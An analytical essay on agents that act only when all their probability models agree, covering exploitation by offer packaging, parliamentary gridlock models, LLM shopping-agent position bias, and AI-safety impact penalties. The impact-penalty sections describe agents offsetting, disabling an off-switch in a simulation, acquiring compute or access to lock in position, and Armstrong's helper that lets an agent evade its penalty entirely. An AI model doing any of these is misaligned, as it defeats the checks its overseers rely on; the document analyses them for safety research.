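The rider is an extra clause that lowers the agent's payoff by 0.4 in both states and benefits the setter. It fails under every model when proposed alone but passes as part of the package, and the setter takes four fifths of the gain. She could take nearly all of it, because any rider that lowers the agent's payoff by less than 0.5 will pass.

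Someone can also use packaging to freeze the agent at (5,5) by insisting that it consider A and B as separate items, which may look like good practice. This works only if the agent takes the items one at a time without expecting the second.

Ali and colleagues find that packaging is even more powerful under majority rule. In one of their examples, the setter can combine public projects, including some that cost more than they are worth, and decide who pays. She gets all the projects passed and makes the voters pay for them. If every voter had a veto, she couldn't do this, because no voter would accept a net loss. An agent that acts only when all its models agree gives each model a veto, so the setter can likewise take only the gain that the package itself creates.

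The agent should treat every combination of parts as a separate option. There are eight combinations here, counting the empty one, and A and B without the rider beats the full package by 0.4 under every model, so the agent should ask for that combination. Testing each part and rejecting any that isn't an improvement given the others works less well. It would catch the rider, but it would also reject A, since adding A to B and the rider is a loss at p = 0.4.

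With 20 parts there are more than a million combinations, so the agent could check only some of them. The setter may also refuse to offer A and B without the rider. If she means it, the agent is better off accepting, because 5.1 is more than 5. If she is bluffing, the agent loses 0.4 by accepting. The unanimity rule can't help the agent find out whether she is bluffing.

### What a sequence of offers cannot do

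There is a limit to what any of these tricks can cost the agent. Let s₀ be its starting baseline, and let s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ be the options it accepts, in order. Suppose its model set P stays the same and each accepted option becomes the next baseline. The agent accepted each option because it was better than the one before under every model. So for every p in P,

**EU_p(s₀) < EU_p(s₁) < … < EU_p(sₙ).**

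Regardless of how proposals are selected, ordered or packaged, the agent ends up better off under every model in its set than when it started, or exactly where it started if it accepted nothing.

Similarly, for every option the agent refuses, at least one of its models rates the agent's final position at least as high as that option. Suppose the agent turns down an option g while its baseline is s₂. Then at least one model rates s₂ at least as high as g, and that same model rates the final position at least as high as s₂. In the example where the agent took (16,0) and turned down 7.6, this is true of the models with p above 0.475.

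There is no such limit on how much can be lost when the agent never sees an option. From (5,5), the agent accepts a sure 5.1 whether the best option it wasn't shown was worth 5.2 or 500. The loss from splitting a good package is also unlimited, because the agent judges each part separately.

The proof holds only if the model set stays fixed. Suppose the agent accepts (16,0) and then learns something that lowers its range for p to between 0.2 and 0.25. The gamble is now worth at most 4, so the agent will swap it for a sure 4.1. Its models agreed unanimously on both trades at the time, but it has ended up with less than the 5 it started with. This is bad luck if the news came by chance, but someone who knows the news beforehand can sell the agent the gamble, release the news and buy the gamble back for less.

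The agent must also have the payoffs right, and its baseline must change only when it accepts something. The relabelled baselines in the previous section break the baseline condition, and so do baselines that shift with the agent's own actions, as in some of the impact penalties in a later section. Considering an offer must not reduce the agent's utility either. An agent that loses 0.01 utility reading each proposal and refuses a hundred of them ends up 1 worse off without leaving its baseline.

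Even when these conditions hold, the limit applies only to expected utility under the agent's own models, not to what actually happens. The agent that took (16,0) gets nothing in state B, where it would have had 5. The limit also doesn't help if the models are wrong. From (5,5), the agent accepts (46,−15), which is worth 9.4 at p = 0.4 and more at every higher p. If the true probability of state G is 0.3, just outside the agent's range, the option is worth only 3.3, less than the 5 it gave up. A setter who suspects that the agent's range is slightly off can use large stakes to turn a small error into a large loss.

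### Offer order and language-model agents

Since 2025, several groups have measured how the order of offers affects language-model agents that shop or negotiate. These agents read the options and pick one. They have no explicit model set and no baseline that they leave only when all their models agree. The experiments therefore can't test the arithmetic above, but they show whether sellers could already profit from the order in which agents see offers.

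Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's language-model agent searches for restaurants or contractors, exchanges messages with their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 chose most evenly in the contractor market, taking the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers.

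The early supplier in the earlier example has a similar advantage, but for a different reason. In the simulated market, the unanimity-gated agent can't switch to another offer after it pays for a proposal. If it could, it would switch to a later offer that every model preferred.

Seeing more options didn't help these agents, so showing an agent more options may not fix omission. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare (the value customers got minus the price they paid) fell by 4.3 percent for GPT-4o, 44 percent for GPT-5 and 65.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may overstate the problem. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they saw.

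The position of a business in the search results mattered much less. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. The much smaller Qwen3-4B chose the one listed third 57.1 percent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 percent for contractors.

Position strongly affected the choices of some of the same models in an online shop. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed agents a page of eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner was about five times as likely to be chosen in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly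 a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only an increase of about 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect also appeared when they received a plain ranked list with no images. The two studies may disagree because the agents in the simulated market could question businesses before choosing, while the shopping agents had to pick straight from the page.

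Later results are also mixed. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents chose the option presented first in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when there was little else to separate the products. An agent that ignored order would choose the first of two products half the time. The paper also notes that if researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results, an agent that always picks the first product looks indifferent between them. In a song-choice experiment reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little position bias, and humans showed more.

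These numbers measure the effect of order and provide little evidence about defaults. Neither the simulated market nor the online shop gave agents a pre-selected option that they would receive by doing nothing. The closest feature was the "Overall Pick" badge that Allouah and colleagues assigned at random. It raised a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9 percent for GPT-4.1 and 42.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the badge is a recommendation, and an agent that did nothing would not have bought the product. A proper test of defaults would compare a cart that already holds a product with an empty one.

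Position bias could also carry over to an agent that acts only when all its models agree, if those models are language models. All three models in the online shop preferred the top row, so requiring them to agree would not cancel that bias. They differed over columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A shop that knew this could put a product where all three tend to like it, or a rival's product where at least one tends not to, since one dissenting model is enough to block a purchase. These tactics would not be reliable for long, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

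## Negotiations in which the last agreement is the next default

The voters in the previous section had fixed preferences, so they cared only about where the sequence of votes would end. Real agreements usually last for a while, and circumstances change in the meantime. In a recession, every party in a parliament may want more public spending. When the economy recovers, some will want to cut it, but by then the higher spending is the default and the others can block the cut. A party that foresees this may vote against the extra spending during the recession, even though it wants it at the time.

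*Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models this problem. In each period, two parties' preferences shift, and then they vote on which of two policies to have. The policy changes only if both agree. Whichever policy is in place determines both parties' payoffs for that period and becomes the default for the next. The current policy has no effect on future preferences, so the default is the only link between periods.

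### A two-day example

Suppose a change would give each of two parties +1 today. Tomorrow it will be worth −3 to the first party and +1 to the second, so the second would veto a return to the old policy.

| Outcome | First party | Second party |
|---|---|---|
| They reject the change today | 0 | 0 |
| They accept it and it becomes the default | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| They accept it and the default resets overnight | 1 | 1 |

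The first party blocks the change, although both would gain from it today, because the second party could veto undoing it tomorrow. If the default resets overnight, both accept, because the first party can simply refuse to adopt the change again. The second party's veto therefore hurts both parties. The second party would gain by promising not to use it tomorrow, but the first party has no reason to believe the promise. If the first party counted tomorrow less than a third as much as today, it would accept, because its gain of 1 today would outweigh its loss of 3 tomorrow.

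In an uncertain version of this example, the change will be worth −3 to the first party tomorrow, as before, with probability 0.4, and +5 with probability 0.6. The second party likes it either way. The first party still blocks the change today, even though its expected value to that party tomorrow is 1.8. If the change turns out to be worth +5, both parties will want it tomorrow and can adopt it then, whatever they did today. Accepting today therefore affects tomorrow's outcome only if the change turns out to be worth −3. That is an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than today's gain of 1.

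Throughout the model, a party's preferred default depends on how it would fare when the two parties disagree, even if it prefers a different policy on average. In an earlier draft, Dziuda and Loeper (2011) give an example where both parties prefer the same policy on average but defend opposite defaults.

### How similar parties reach gridlock

Over many days the effect reinforces itself. Suppose two parties, the spenders and the savers, choose each day between low and high spending. Low spending gives both a payoff of 0. High spending gives the spenders 0.4 plus a random shock, and the savers −0.4 plus the same shock. The shock is drawn anew each day from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Both parties value a payoff tomorrow at 90 percent of the same payoff today.

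On the last day there is no later default to protect, so each party votes for whatever gives it the higher payoff. They disagree when the shock is between −0.4 and 0.4, which happens 31 percent of the time. If the savers accept high spending the day before, they will be stuck with it on the last day whenever the parties disagree. They would then lose 0.4 on average, and they value tomorrow at 90 percent, so they agree to high spending only if they gain more than 0.9 × 0.31 × 0.4 = 0.11 from it. The spenders likewise agree to low spending only if they gain more than 0.11. These thresholds make disagreement more likely that day, so the default matters more one day earlier, when the threshold is 0.18. The day before that, it is 0.23.

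Far enough from the end, the default almost never changes, so savers who agree to high spending expect to lose 0.4 a day from then on. Each day counts 90 percent as much as the day before, so the margin reaches 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. Savers then agree only after a shock of at least four standard deviations, which happens about once in 30,000 days. If each vote affected only that day's spending, the parties would agree on 69 percent of days.

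More patient parties vote for opposite policies more often, but the increase is not gradual. If the parties value tomorrow at 50 percent of today, they vote for opposite policies on 38 percent of days, and at 80 percent they do so on 49 percent of days. At 90 percent they do so on over 99.9 percent of days, because each increase in blocking is then enough to justify a larger one.

The 2016 paper concludes that complete gridlock can occur even between parties with arbitrarily similar preferences, provided they are patient enough. For example, suppose high spending gives the spenders 0.1 and the savers −0.1 before the shock, and both value tomorrow at 99 percent of today. Their preferences conflict on only 8 percent of days. In the mildest of the model's solutions, they vote against each other on 9 percent of days. In another, each expects the other to block nearly every change, so the default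 seems likely to last almost forever and is worth defending under nearly any conditions. Neither gives way unless the shock exceeds ten standard deviations.

Which solution applies depends on what the parties expect of each other. If the last day is known, reasoning backwards from it leads only to the mild solution, as Dziuda and Loeper (2010) prove in their first draft for parties that want opposite defaults. So in this example, gridlock between near-identical parties is possible but far from certain. In another case in the same draft, a known last day doesn't help. The parties' preferences vary independently and are sometimes extreme, and two almost identical parties become strongly attached to opposite defaults because each wants the default that the other is less likely to vote for.

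These results are all theoretical. The numbers show how strong the mechanism can be under its assumptions, but they are little evidence of how strong it is in any actual parliament.

### Why a wider consensus requirement makes it worse

The mechanism needs two different voters whose consent matters. Under simple majority rule, the voter in the middle decides every change in either direction, so she can always change the policy back and has no reason to protect a default. When a change needs more than a simple majority, the decision depends on two voters whose views are further apart.

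Suppose seven voters get payoffs from high spending of −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before the common shock. They again value tomorrow's payoffs at 90 percent of today's. Solving the model gives these results, using the mildest solution where there are several.

| Votes needed for a change | Days when the deciding voters' preferences conflict | Days when they vote against each other |
|---|---|---|
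| 4 of 7 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 of 7 | 16% | 19% |
| 6 of 7 | 24% | 33% |
| 7 of 7 | 31% | over 99.9% |

The 2010 draft gives three reasons for this. The deciding voters are further apart, so their preferences conflict more often. Voters at the extremes also defend their preferred default more stubbornly than moderate voters do, even under the same rule. Finally, because voters at the extremes now decide, the default changes less often, which gives everyone more reason to fight over it.

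Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, extend the analysis to lawmaking and find that this strategic polarisation increases with the degree of consensus required, with how much the environment changes, and with how far apart the parties expect future lawmakers to be. They conclude that earlier work underestimated how much checks and balances slow down legislation. This is unwelcome for a unanimity-gated agent, because unanimity, the last row of the table, requires the most consensus.

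### From parties to models

The two-day example becomes a negotiation if each plausible model is a party with a veto. As before, the models include every probability p of state G from 0.4 to 0.6. A change pays 1 more than the baseline today in either state. Tomorrow it pays 9 more in state G and 11 less in state B, and the agent doesn't learn the state overnight. Tomorrow's expected value is therefore −3 at p = 0.4 and +1 at p = 0.6, which are the payoffs of the first and second parties.

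If the agent accepts the change and it becomes the baseline, the agent won't reverse it tomorrow, because returning to the old baseline would gain 3 if p = 0.4 but lose 1 if p = 0.6. Whether it accepts the change today depends on how it scores the change.

| How the agent scores the change today | Score at p = 0.4 | Score at p = 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's payoff only | 1 | 1 | accepts, then can't leave |
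| Both days, assuming it can return if it wants to | 1 | 2 | accepts, then can't leave |
| Both days, foreseeing its own freeze | −2 | 2 | refuses |
| Both days, when the baseline resets overnight | 1 | 1 | accepts, then returns |

The first two agents end up 2 worse off at p = 0.4, although the change was an improvement under every model. The previous section guaranteed that a sequence of unanimous improvements can't leave the agent worse off under any of its models, but that guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumed that payoffs stay the same. Free trials that renew automatically could exploit this. The first month is an improvement under every model, and after that the agent keeps paying as long as the subscription is worth it under at least one model.

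The third agent behaves like the first party. But its models are probability distributions, which don't plan or bargain as parties do, so the analogy holds only if the agent scores an option by its later consequences, including its own later freezes. The calculation is then the same as in the parliament. Dziuda and Loeper assume that each party votes as if its own vote decided the matter, and an agent that checks a change under each model in turn does the equivalent.

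The agent still has two advantages over negotiating parties. Evidence may eventually settle the models' disagreement, whereas parties can go on wanting different things indefinitely. The agent can also commit itself to a later step, which the parties can't do. The plan "accept the change today and return tomorrow" is worth 1 under every model. If the baseline is a plan, as in Bewley's theory, then once the agent adopts this one, returning is the default and keeping the change would require unanimity. The freeze is therefore mainly a risk for agents whose baseline is whatever is currently in place. Other agents can rely on the two-step plan only if returning is physically possible, the plan is among their options, and they remember it the next day.

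When an agent can't commit like this, it may do much worse by its own standards because of its caution. In the example of savers and spenders, gridlock is worth either 0 or −0.4 a day to the savers, depending on the default. If the spenders decided alone, the savers would average about 0.11, because the two groups usually agree. If the savers decided alone, the spenders would average 0.51, compared with at most 0.4 in gridlock. If these groups were two models inside one agent, the agent would do better according to each model by following the other model alone than by following the unanimity rule.

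### What the agent does for the sake of its next baseline

A far-sighted agent may refuse improvements that all its models agree on for today, because of the baseline they would set for later negotiations. An outsider can therefore cause a freeze without making an offer look bad, simply by making it look hard to reverse, for example by persuading the agent that nobody will offer a return tomorrow. The outsider can also make today's circumstances look temporary, since an agent is most reluctant to adapt to its situation when it believes that situation is about to change. In the 2010 draft, a party's margin shrinks in proportion as today's conditions become more likely to persist, because a change that suits lasting conditions will keep bringing benefits.

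The agent may also do the opposite and accept a loss to get into a position. Suppose a safeguard will be worth +4 tomorrow under one of the agent's two models and −1 under the other, and each model is equally likely to be the one that gives +4. The models will then disagree, so the agent won't be able to install the safeguard if it is missing or remove it if it is in place. As of today, the safeguard's expected value tomorrow is 1.5 under both models, so the agent will accept a loss of up to 1.5 today to install it. Someone who looks only at today's payoffs will see the agent choose something that every model rates as a loss.

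Here the option is a safeguard, but the same calculation applies to more computing power or wider access rights. The unanimity rule would stop the agent from acquiring them tomorrow, so the agent has a reason to acquire them today, while its models still agree. *Voting Rules in a Changing Environment* (Loeper and Dziuda, 2014) describes a similar motive in lawmakers, who favour policies that make their own consent more likely to be needed in later votes. Processes that the agent starts can serve the same purpose, as the next section, on impact penalties, explains.

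The agent may also choose a worse version of a change because it will be easier to drop. Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues (2019) show how this can happen in *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments*. In the two-day example, suppose a clumsier version of the change gives both parties 0.8 today, but tomorrow is worth −3.2 to the first and −0.5 to the second. Both will then want to drop it, so the first party can safely accept it today. Both get 0.8 instead of 0.

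This works only if the second party is unlikely to make tomorrow's proposal. If it does, it will offer to swap the clumsy version for the original change, and the first party will accept, because −3 is better than −3.2. The first party should therefore refuse the clumsy version today if the second party has more than about a 27 percent chance of proposing tomorrow. Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that such reasoning may explain why some opponents of climate policy preferred regulations to a carbon tax, which would have been cheaper but harder to repeal. Similarly, a seller can sometimes get an agent to accept an option by adding a flaw that all the agent's models will dislike later.

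Requiring all models to agree before the agent leaves a safe baseline, but only a majority before it returns, may not prevent lock-in. In an example from the 2011 draft, three voters choose between two policies, and the rule protects one of them by requiring unanimity to leave it and a simple majority to return. If the voters looked only at the current day, the protected policy would be in place 45 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent under simple majority both ways. With far-sighted voters, it is in place 0.04 percent of the time, because the voter whose consent is needed for a return knows how hard it would be to leave again and almost always refuses. The parameters in this example favour a strong effect, but the 2018 paper also finds that lawmakers' strategic behaviour works against any bias built into the voting rule.

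### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a policy expire on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. In the two-day example, a clause that expires overnight is the reset in the table, and both parties accept the change. A two-day clause doesn't help because the change would still be in place when the parties disagree. British income tax expires every year unless Parliament votes for it again. According to the 2011 draft, 24 American states automatically close certain agencies unless lawmakers renew them.

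Dziuda and Loeper recommend such clauses. If the default does not depend on the parties' last agreement, each party can vote on the day's payoffs alone. The 2011 draft proves that a default fixed in advance, and chosen well for each set of conditions, gives the parties at least as much in total as one that follows their last agreement. A single default for all conditions may do worse than one that follows the last agreement when conditions change rarely but drastically, because the parties' own choices then tend to leave a suitable default in place. In the draft's numerical example, though, the difference is small.

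The first drawback of an expiry clause is that good changes lapse. Suppose tomorrow's payoffs are −0.5 for the first party and +4 for the second. Without the clause, both accept the change and get 0.5 and 5 in total. With it, the first party refuses to renew and they get 1 each. The second party would therefore veto the clause. In the original example, where the first party loses 3, the second would accept the clause because it would otherwise get nothing. The 2010 draft uses this to explain why legislators may not adopt sunset clauses even when the clauses would raise their total payoff. The designer of an agent doesn't face this veto, because she can impose expiry dates herself.

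Renewal also takes work. Austen-Smith and colleagues note that lawmakers must act on every expiry date, even if nothing has changed, and that interest groups often get temporary laws extended. For an agent, returning to the old baseline may be wasteful or even dangerous. If undoing the change lowers value by more than 1, the two-day reset is no longer worth having, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

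Expiry dates also make a denial-of-service attack easier. Suppose the agent has moved from (5,5) to (9,4), and an attacker then gets a model with p = 0.1 into its set. That model rates (9,4) at 4.5, which is below 5, but the other models still prefer it. Without an expiry date, the agent keeps (9,4) because the models don't agree on going back. If the agreement expires, the agent returns to (5,5) and the new model blocks renewal. Shorter terms make the agent easier to freeze because each expiry gives the attacker another chance. An operator can use the same method to end something harmful that the agent would otherwise have continued.

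The date also gives leverage to whoever makes the next proposal, because the old default returns when a useful arrangement expires. An Oregon school board has the same advantage when its schools will close unless voters accept its proposal.

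## Impact penalties: how an agent can move the baseline it is measured against

The two parties in the previous section bargained over the default they would face tomorrow. An agent working alone can change its next default just by acting, if its baseline is whatever would happen without it. AI safety researchers found this problem while designing impact penalties, which reduce an agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires.

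Designers want such penalties because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to cross a room quickly when a vase stands in the shortest path. If nobody mentioned the vase, the agent walks through it. Their remedy is to subtract a charge from the agent's reward at every step:

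**total reward = task reward − β × (distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state)**

The number β sets how heavily the agent is penalized for a change. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly, but an agent making an omelette still breaks the eggs because it can't earn the reward any other way.

An agent with an impact penalty weighs the change it causes against reward, whereas a unanimity-gated agent refuses a change if any of its models rates it as worse. Both need a baseline, and the work on impact penalties shows how an agent's behaviour depends on which baseline is chosen.

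### Three baselines and the behaviour each rewards

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent was switched on. This works as long as nothing but the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent receives a penalty for a change it didn't cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which is called interference.

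The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent is no longer penalized for it. In a second simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting.

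*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with the result of doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, and from then on the intact vase is part of the baseline. However, the agent can escape penalties for delayed effects. If it puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact when the agent makes the comparison. One step later, doing nothing already leads to a broken vase, so the agent is never penalized for the damage.

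| Baseline | What the agent compares the world with | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent was switched on | Interference: it takes away the customer's sushi |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: it rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing at this step | Delayed effects: it puts a vase on the belt for free |

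Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents in these simulations and scored them from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the desired one. In the restaurant, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but two of the three penalties they tested reduced the score to 0 when the baseline was the starting state. In the vase simulation, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but several penalties reduced the score to 0 when used with the inaction baseline, so a penalty with the wrong baseline can be worse than none. The researchers designed each simulation to bring out one fault, so the scores are weak evidence of how often these faults would occur elsewhere.

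The usual fix for delayed effects is an inaction rollout. The agent simulates two futures, one in which it acts now and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from now on, and is penalized for the difference between them. If the action will cause a vase on the belt to break later, the vase breaks only in the first future, so the penalty includes the breakage.

Turner and colleagues show how much this can matter with an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. Their penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve various other goals, and in this example the only such goal is to stay switched on. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it one step later. Measured against being shut down, the penalty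 is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. At a γ of 0.996, the default in their experiments, this is 250. In a simulation with such an off-switch and randomly generated goals in the penalty, their version without rollouts disabled the switch.

Rollouts can leave an agent without an incentive to undo its side effects. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop. With a rollout, it is penalized for the consequences of an open door when it opens the door. The open door then becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends the never-acted baseline for this reason, although that brings back offsetting. Offsetting is sometimes desirable, as when the agent closes the door.

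*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) stresses that doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An impact penalty that uses that crash as its baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car.

### Armstrong's helper

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in his February 2020 post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that an agent can completely defeat stepwise inaction by building a helper.

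1. The agent builds a second machine, which pursues the same reward and makes sure that the agent can always do nothing.
2. From then on, the agent does nothing.
3. At each step, the penalty compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. These are the same, so the penalty is zero.
4. The helper does whatever earns the most reward, and its effects become part of the baseline.

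This works for any distance measure, because the distance between two identical states is zero. It assumes that the world is predictable, since otherwise chance events would add to the penalty. It doesn't work against the never-acted baseline if the penalty compares features of the world, because the helper wouldn't exist if the agent had never acted.

The agent can still be penalized for building the helper, and the replies in the comments focus on this step. With inaction rollouts, the agent compares a future that contains the helper with one that doesn't, so it should be penalized for the helper's later effects when it builds the helper. One commenter noted that from then on, the stepwise baseline in effect becomes an inaction baseline. In an earlier example of Armstrong's, the rollouts missed the helper because the penalty tracked only whether the agent itself could press a red button,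 and the helper never pressed it. The designer could add a goal that any active helper would affect, such as reaching any state other than the one before the helper existed.

Another commenter pointed out that the penalty for creating a helper also has to exceed the penalty for doing the task without one. Designers have to keep penalties low enough for the agent to do something useful, and a carefully designed helper may incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the work. On the winding road, an agent with rollouts is penalized each time it turns the wheel, because turning leads to a different future from crashing. It might do better to take a single penalty for creating a helper that does all the driving.

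Armstrong answered the point about rollouts in *(In)action rollouts*. The rollouts measure what the agent could achieve if it did nothing for a while and then pursued some other goal. The agent can therefore program the helper to keep those abilities at their baseline level only when the agent actually does this. The agent then signals that it is doing something else, perhaps by taking a slightly different but harmless action, and the helper is almost free to do as it likes. A commenter doubted that a helper could keep every ability at its baseline level, for every goal and every delay, without doing nothing itself. The commenter also argued that the agent would still incur some penalty if the helper achieved one of the goals.

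Armstrong's argument seems right about stepwise inaction without rollouts. With rollouts, whether it holds depends on what the penalty measures. If it measures the state of the world, it includes the helper's predicted effects, though perhaps with too little weight. If it measures the agent's own abilities, the helper can become powerful while those abilities stay the same. *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong's summary of the series, similarly concludes that a helper mostly defeats penalties meant to limit the agent's power, but not penalties meant to keep enough states of the world within the agent's reach. These are all thought experiments, and they assume that the agent can build a capable and obedient machine in a single action. A program that can start another copy of itself comes fairly close to doing this.

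### A process the agent starts but won't stop

A unanimity-gated agent can have the same problem even without a helper and without trying to avoid a penalty. As before, its baseline is (5,5) and p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 across its models. It can start a process, such as an automated trading program, that will yield (5.1,5.1) if the agent stops it tomorrow and (10,0) if the agent leaves it running.

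The agent plans to start a process today and stop it tomorrow. That plan gains 0.1 under every model, so the agent starts the process. The next day, doing nothing means letting the process run, so the baseline is (10,0).

| Day | Baseline | Option | Gain at p = 0.4 | Gain at p = 0.6 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | (5,5) | Start, then stop tomorrow: (5.1,5.1) | +0.1 | +0.1 | accepts |
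| Today | (5,5) | Start and leave running: (10,0) | −1 | +1 | refuses |
| Tomorrow | (10,0) | Stop: (5.1,5.1) | +1.1 | −0.9 | refuses |

Stopping is better only in models where p is below 0.51. These make up just over half of the interval, but the agent doesn't stop because it needs all its models to agree. It ends up with (10,0), which it would have refused at the start. The automatically renewing trial in the previous section trapped its user in a similar way, but here the agent can get trapped without anyone else being involved.

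The earlier guarantee that a sequence of accepted offers can't leave the agent worse off under any of its models doesn't apply here, because the agent accepted (5.1,5.1) but its baseline became (10,0). The possible loss has no limit. Suppose the process pays 50 in state G and loses 62 in state B if it keeps running. At p = 0.6 this is worth 5.2, slightly more than stopping, so the agent leaves it running. At p = 0.4 it is worth −17.2. The agent would refuse this gamble if offered it directly, but someone could get the agent to take it by offering a one-day trial with a sure gain of 0.1.

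### What foresight requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses preferences that can lead people to make a series of choices that serve their own lasting concerns badly. Philosophers call people naive if they ignore this problem and sophisticated if they predict their later choices and plan around them. A sophisticated agent would work out today that its models will disagree tomorrow and that it will leave the process running. Starting the process therefore amounts to choosing (10,0), which is worth only 4 at p = 0.4, so the agent would refuse to start it.

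To do this, the agent has to predict what doing nothing will mean tomorrow, which depends on the options it will have and the models that will be in its set. The models are the hardest to predict. Suppose the set includes only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.5. Leaving the process running is then worth at most 5, so stopping it is better under every model. The agent correctly predicts this and starts the process. If an attacker gets a model with p = 0.55 into the set overnight, the running process is worth 5.5 under that model. Stopping is then no longer better under every model, so the agent can't stop the process. The agent's predictions therefore protect it only if they also account for tampering.

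Foresight also takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to reason backwards from the last decision. With ten options a day for ten days, there are ten billion possible sequences.

An inaction rollout is a less demanding safeguard. The agent judges each step as if it would do nothing afterwards. Starting the process then counts as (10,0), and the agent refuses without predicting its own choices. This also restores the guarantee, because tomorrow's baseline is "start, then do nothing", which is the option the agent would have to accept today. The baseline therefore changes only when that option is acceptable under every model. The agent still needs to predict correctly what the process will do if left alone.

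The drawback is that the agent will refuse to start any task that would be bad to leave half finished, just as a surgeon would never operate if she judged the first incision as if she would stop there.

If a timer stops the process automatically, the agent can get the gain as well. Tomorrow's baseline is then (5.1, 5.1), and the agent can keep the process running only if all its models agree. At p = 0.4, keeping it running is worth 4, which is less than 5.1, so the agent lets the timer stop it.

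| How the agent handles the process | Decision today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it will stop it tomorrow | starts it | (10,0) |
| Predicts its own choice tomorrow | refuses | (5,5) |
| Judges the start as if it will then do nothing | refuses | (5,5) |
| Starts it with a timer | starts it | (5.1,5.1) |

The agent could also keep comparing its options with its original baseline of (5,5). Tomorrow it would find that stopping beats (5,5) under every model and that letting the process run doesn't, so it would stop. But suppose stopping yields only (4.9,4.9). Then neither option beats (5,5), and under the rule the agent should stay at a baseline that no longer exists. It needs another rule for such cases.

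Agents with impact penalties can also depart from their own plans. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, concludes that this happens because the penalty involves optimising over the agent's possible policies, not because the baseline resets at each step. In this example, however, the reset is enough to make the unanimity-gated agent depart from its plan, since the agent would have stopped the process if its baseline had stayed at (5,5).

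### Measuring from the most conservative option

The baseline could be the most cautious action available at each step, rather than doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) develops this idea for AI agents that may be more capable than the systems overseeing them.

1. The main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of them is a designated baseline action, which the method assumes to be harmless.
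2. A group of overseers, which may be weaker models, score every action.
3. Each action's penalty is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between its score and the baseline action's score.
4. The system takes the action with the highest U − λ × penalty, where λ sets how cautious it is.
5. It then learns how much harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds η × (harm − α) to λ. Here α is the harm rate the user will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments.

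The differences count in both directions, so an action pays the same penalty whether the overseers consider it better or worse than the baseline. If λ is high enough, the system always takes the baseline action, which does no harm. Overman and Bayati use this to prove a limit on average harm for any sequence of situations. With λ starting at λ₀, and λ̄ the level at which the system always takes the baseline action, average harm after n steps is at most

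**α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.**

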